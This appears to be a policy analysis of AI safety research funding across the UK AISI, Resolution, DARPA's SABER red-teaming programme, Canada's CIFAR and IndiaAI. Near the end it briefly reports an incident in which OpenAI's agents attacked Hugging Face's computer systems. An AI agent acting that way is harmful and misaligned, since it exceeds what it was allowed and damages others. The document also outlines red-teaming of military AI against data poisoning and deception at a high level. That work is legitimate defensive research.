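OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other companies in the coalition also have a commercial interest in the results. Because AISI relies on developers' goodwill, it might hesitate to fund work that embarrasses a donor, or gradually favour work that donors find useful.

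OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that experts had already reviewed. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, just before the awards.

That defence is weaker for the other companies and for any future round. Under AISI's rules, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belonged to the coalition from the start. A company could affect the results without blocking critical research, by giving high scores to projects that would help its own products. There is no public evidence that any company did this, and LawZero's grant funded a design quite unlike the AI agents the companies sell. AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing each funder's scores alongside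 the grants that funder paid for.

If AISI had turned down the £12 million from OpenAI, Microsoft and the other later partners, the fund's original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at the average grant size, instead of 60. Taxpayers could also reasonably object to paying the full cost of making commercial products safe. On balance, the first round looks like good value for the public, but before running another, AISI should take away the funders' right to score applications.

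Private charity may not be much more independent. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment proves too difficult. Yet it expects a large share of the field's new money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public.

### Whether small grants are enough

A grant of £200,000 pays for a very small team, and time is short. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended that Alignment Project grants last six to 24 months, but only four to six months when AISI itself was the funder. One applicant pointed out that starting a project within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone.

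Resolution's founders, who have inside knowledge of the scheme, argue more broadly against relying on scattered groups. They say that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. In their view, small groups struggle to pay for engineers, for the security that companies may demand before sharing unreleased models, and for the computing power to automate research. They also think these groups exchange ideas too slowly. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, groups that compare notes every six months will do so only a handful of times before then.

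The founders still want to back many approaches, because they don't think any single one is very likely to succeed. They want to put those approaches in one organisation of 40 to 80 people, where a few research directors have considerable freedom but report to Irving. In July 2026 Resolution received a $160 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is roughly £120 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project shared among its 60 projects. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

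A single large organisation also has weaknesses. Researchers who share a building and a boss are more likely to make the same mistake than 60 separate teams, and the harm in the earlier calculation came from such shared errors. Resolution also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing for them, and it does not plan to train people who need substantial mentoring. AISI's grants can reach these people, and also suit work that needs little equipment, such as mathematics or economic theory.

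AISI's case for funding many approaches is weakest on what happens after the first grant. Exploratory grants are a cheap way to find out which ideas deserve more money, and AISI presented its systemic safety grants that way, but someone then has to provide the money. There is no public sign of the larger systemic safety grants, and the Alignment Project's second round did not open on time. A researcher whose AISI project goes well may have to look elsewhere for funding. One possible source is Resolution, which has set aside a small part of its grant for outside work.

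## Funding safety for national needs at DARPA, in Canada and in India

DARPA, CIFAR and IndiaAI all take the view that a government should pay first for safety in the systems its own forces, firms and citizens use. They fund research to protect particular groups, such as American soldiers who will depend on driverless vehicles, Canadian patients whose records a model might leak, and Indians who might be fooled by a faked voice. Much of the research AISI funds, by contrast, would be as useful in Brazil or Japan as in Britain.

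There are good reasons for this view. A government can act on what it learns about its own systems. If an army vehicle fails a test, the army can keep it out of service. The work protects taxpayers from harms they already face. Some of it would not happen without public funding, since an American AI company has little reason to check whether a farming chatbot gives women in India worse advice than men.

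Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office that later started SABER, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that he wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on". He said the Defense Department's needs can differ from those of industry and universities, partly because they have access to different data and computing power.

### SABER and its red team

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that an attacker could manipulate AI systems, according to DARPA's *SABER* page. They have mostly done so in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the system. Nobody knows how well the same attacks would work on a battlefield, so commanders can't tell how risky it is to use AI there. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER program, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that soldiers "deserve to know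 the AI they're using is secure".

Bastian aims to build one very good red team that the rest of the Defense Department can copy. Contractors develop the tools, one contractor combines them into a single toolkit, and a government team uses it in field exercises. The targets are self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that US forces could deploy within one to three years.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a 24-month plan. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, which the army wants for jobs such as carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and spends the remaining time writing up its methods. The early exercises measure how well the red team does, so that Bastian can later see whether it improves.

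DARPA therefore judges SABER by the skill of its red team, not by whether the vehicles become safer. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team would share its findings with the defenders, but that strengthening the defences was outside the programme. It also states that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope. Some of what SABER produces may end up as weapons, which is a reasonable aim for a defence agency but very different from what AISI or CIFAR means by safety.

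DARPA told an applicant that SABER does not cover large language models. The programme concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that recognise or classify things, such as an obstacle in front of a vehicle, instead of producing text or images. DARPA told applicants to expect a small model of this kind on board a drone. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that SABER left out language models because companies were already red-teaming them but were not focused on "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. This is a sound use of public money as long as the companies test language models well, but SABER will provide little evidence about any language models that officers use to analyse intelligence or plan operations.

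Some of SABER's contracts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and the software company Kitware announced a $4 million contract.

Bastian probably still runs SABER. DARPA listed him as a program manager in December 2026, when he was also chief technology officer for the army's head of personnel. But his profile does not mention SABER, and the programme's page does not list a manager.

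In May 2026 DARPA (2026) changed the name of his office from the Information Innovation Office to the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name the agency had used in the 1960s. Patrick Lincoln now directs it, a job Kathleen Fisher held before she moved to ARIA. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reported that under the second Trump administration DARPA was adding faster deployment of AI to its traditional long-term research. SABER should be fairly secure under that policy, because it tests machines that are almost ready for use.

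### What DARPA tried before SABER

SABER follows several DARPA programmes on whether soldiers can trust AI. The four earlier programmes in the table each had at least two managers. The date beside each name is when an official source listed that person as manager, unless the table gives their full term.

| Programme | Aim | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI), 2017–2021 | Models that can explain their decisions | David Gunning (April 2018); Matt Turek (May 2022) |
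| Assured Autonomy, announced August 2017 | Evidence that machines stay safe as they learn | Sandeep Neema, at DARPA July 2016 to September 2022; William Martin (May 2022) |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced February 2019 | Defences against attempts to fool AI | Hava Siegelmann (February 2019); Bruce Draper (December 2021) |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | AI that combines learning from data with logical reasoning | Sandeep Neema; Alvaro Velasquez (no date) |

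Gunning ran XAI during his third stint at DARPA, according to DARPA's *The AI intermediary* (2018). In his second, from 2003 to 2008, he managed a project that led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. DARPA's *XAI* page says that future soldiers would need to understand AI systems to know when to trust them. Explainable models can be less accurate, so the programme funded a range of techniques that would let developers choose their own balance between accuracy and explainability. It also studied the psychology of explanation. The researchers' toolkit site, XAITK, gives the programme's dates. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), from the Pentagon's testing office, named Turek as the programme's lead after the research had ended.

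When DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, Neema pointed out that safety standards assumed a human operator and a machine that stopped learning once in use. Counting accidents instead was impractical because it could take millions of physical trials over several decades. Neema wanted tools that would show whether a system met stated safety goals and update the evidence as the system learned. His aim was close to the formal guarantees that ARIA and the NSF later funded. According to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema* page, he also started ANSR. Martin was leading Assured Autonomy a few months before Neema left, according to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022). CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, lists Velasquez as ANSR's manager.

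GARD is the programme closest to SABER. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Siegelmann complained that researchers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. Existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had expected. She hoped for defences more like an immune system, which can respond to many threats and remember them.

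Draper, who took over from her, wanted outsiders to help, and argued that cryptography had improved because its researchers let anyone try to break their systems. DARPA (2021) released GARD's testing tools to the public, including a set of defences that Google researchers knew were broken, so that others could practise finding the faults. SABER is much more secretive, because a public list of weaknesses in American military vehicles would help an enemy. People who take part in its exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. Civilian developers will therefore learn less from SABER than they did from GARD.

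According to Turek, DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's central AI office by March 2024. GARD, like HACMS, continued after its first manager left.

### Canada: safety as a condition for using AI

The Canadian government created CAISI in November 2024, and CIFAR appointed the two co-directors of its research programme a month later. *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024) describes Papernot as a University of Toronto computer scientist who studies the privacy and security of machine learning. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on human rights and the regulation of AI in health care. They chair the council that advises CIFAR, and Brooks wrote that the council would meet monthly to set priorities and make funding decisions. If it works that way, the two have considerable influence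 over who gets money.

They have C$27 million to spend. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, they chose to start with present and emerging risks such as deepfakes, misinformation, bias and loss of privacy, and to leave possible threats to humanity's survival until later. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use to avoid spreading the money too thinly.

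Their main argument is that people will not use AI they consider unsafe. "Safety is a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI," Papernot said. As one example, he cited Canada's public health system, which holds a great deal of sensitive information that he said existing privacy technology could not adequately protect from general-purpose AI. The argument makes safety research easier to defend to a government that wants economic growth, but it is less helpful when researchers conclude that a hospital shouldn't adopt a product at all.

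The programme has two main kinds of grant. Catalyst Grants pay C$100,000 for a year. CIFAR had planned to award up to six, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, but Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported ten in June 2025. Each grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, in line with the co-directors' aim of training a new generation of Canadian specialists.

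One grant went to Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto, for chemistry laboratories in which AI runs the experiments. He borrowed ideas from aviation. The laboratory will have a device like an aircraft's black box, several AI agents to oversee safety, and a digital copy to help monitor conditions.

The larger grants give networks of researchers up to C$700,000 over two or three years. In November 2025 CIFAR launched networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, according to a headline listed by Brooks. Judges need to know whether a recording is genuine regardless of how the most advanced AI develops, and language is an obvious concern in a country with two official languages. If CIFAR created one network on each subject and gave both the maximum, the two networks and the first ten Catalyst Grants would cost C$2.4 million, less than a tenth of the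 budget.

Papernot and Régis were still co-directors in June 2025, when they commented on the Catalyst Grants. CIFAR doesn't appear to have announced successors, so they probably still hold the role in December 2026, though this is less certain than it is for Bastian.

### India: home-grown tools and a delayed institute

IndiaAI, part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs the IndiaAI Mission, a broad national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). The mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar covers safety research. Abhishek Singh led the mission as chief executive, with Kavita Bhatia as chief operating officer, until Saurabh Vijay and Sudeep Shrivastava replaced them in June 2026. Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes Vijay as a career civil servant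 and engineer who headed the authority that issues India's national identity numbers. Shrivastava is a senior official at the ministry.

The pillar has held two funding rounds, both before they arrived. News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024) reported that IndiaAI chose eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals in October 2024. Their subjects included reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The second round opened that December and drew over 400 proposals. Ten months later, Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) listed five winners. Neither announcement included funding amounts for individual projects.

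Both announcements stressed "indigenous" tools, meaning ones made in India, and the government argued that these should reflect the country's own social and technical conditions. Three of the five later projects detect deepfakes. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Mandi is working with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh on faked video and audio and forged signatures. The fourth project looks for gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and the fifth is building a tool to test the security of generative AI. The focus on deepfakes makes sense for a programme that puts citizens' immediate needs first, because a police laboratory can use a good detector straight away.

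IndiaAI was far more selective than AISI, though. It accepted fewer than one in 250 proposals in the first round and about one in 80 in the second, while AISI accepted one in 13 for the Alignment Project. Many proposals may have been weak, but with so few places IndiaAI probably turned away some good work.

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 but had still not formally set it up in October 2026. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Shrivastava said that 13 projects were in place and that the mission intended to add more once the institute formally existed. That is the total from the two earlier rounds, so the new leaders had apparently added none in their first four months.

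Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, criticised India's progress at the same event, saying that the country had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems, and its developers choose which failures to test for. If Indian developers rely on foreign benchmarks, they may miss faults that appear only in Indian languages or settings. Vatsa's criticism is especially awkward for IndiaAI because he accepts its aim of national self-reliance and says India has not achieved it.

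IndiaAI has funded work on this problem. The farming project is meant to create public resources for benchmarking gender bias, and IIT Jodhpur itself leads one of the deepfake projects. But a test of bias in farming advice would cover only a small part of AI safety. A year after IndiaAI chose the project, Vatsa still saw no Indian benchmark. Business Standard reported no direct reply from Shrivastava.

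### The most advanced models

A programme built around national needs can neglect the most powerful AI systems, most of which come from a few companies in the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led, warned in January 2025 that AI agents might do things they shouldn't or that attackers might take control of them, as Hemmadi reported. It also warned that models with better reasoning could help people find security holes or develop diseases, and a deepfake detector doesn't protect against any of these risks. Canada and India would suffer too if a foreign model caused a disaster, so research on such models is arguably a national need.

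Every funder may leave research on the systems that worry Bengio most to someone else. Bastian leaves language models to industry, while a smaller country can assume that the US or British government is watching the companies. Each decision is reasonable for the official who makes it, but together they could leave very little independent research on those systems.

Papernot and Régis have a fairly good answer. They used Bengio's report to choose their first topics and said only that they would start with present risks. At least four of their first ten grants also bear on advanced models. Bengio is developing a monitor for AI agents, and Gillian Hadfield is using debates between agents to improve how they reason about human values. Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for weaknesses in language models, and Sheila McIlraith is turning written instructions into formal rules for agents to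 follow. Canadian public bodies also support the Alignment Project. The Canadian programme's weakness is its small scale, as each of the four grants lasts one year and pays for at most two junior researchers.

Shrivastava takes the most advanced models seriously but focuses mainly on regulation. In his October speech he mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, a model with tightly restricted access, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He said these showed a dire need for rules, and that India and other countries should help write them instead of leaving that to the United States and China. India would have more to contribute to those rules if its own researchers were testing these models. Of the five projects in the second round, only the security tool for generative AI comes close to such testing.

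Money limits what any of these programmes can do about the largest models. Lowey compared Canada's C$27 million with the roughly US$25 billion that Amazon alone expected to invest each quarter of 2025, mostly in AI. Régis said she saw no easy solution to the gap, and Papernot said that the government's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat". But he suggested that a small funder could still be useful by supporting cryptography that would let an AI developer, rather than regulators and the public, bear the cost of testing whether its system has a required property. CIFAR could pay for that research without buying the computers needed to train a leading model, but a government would still have to make companies use the cryptography.
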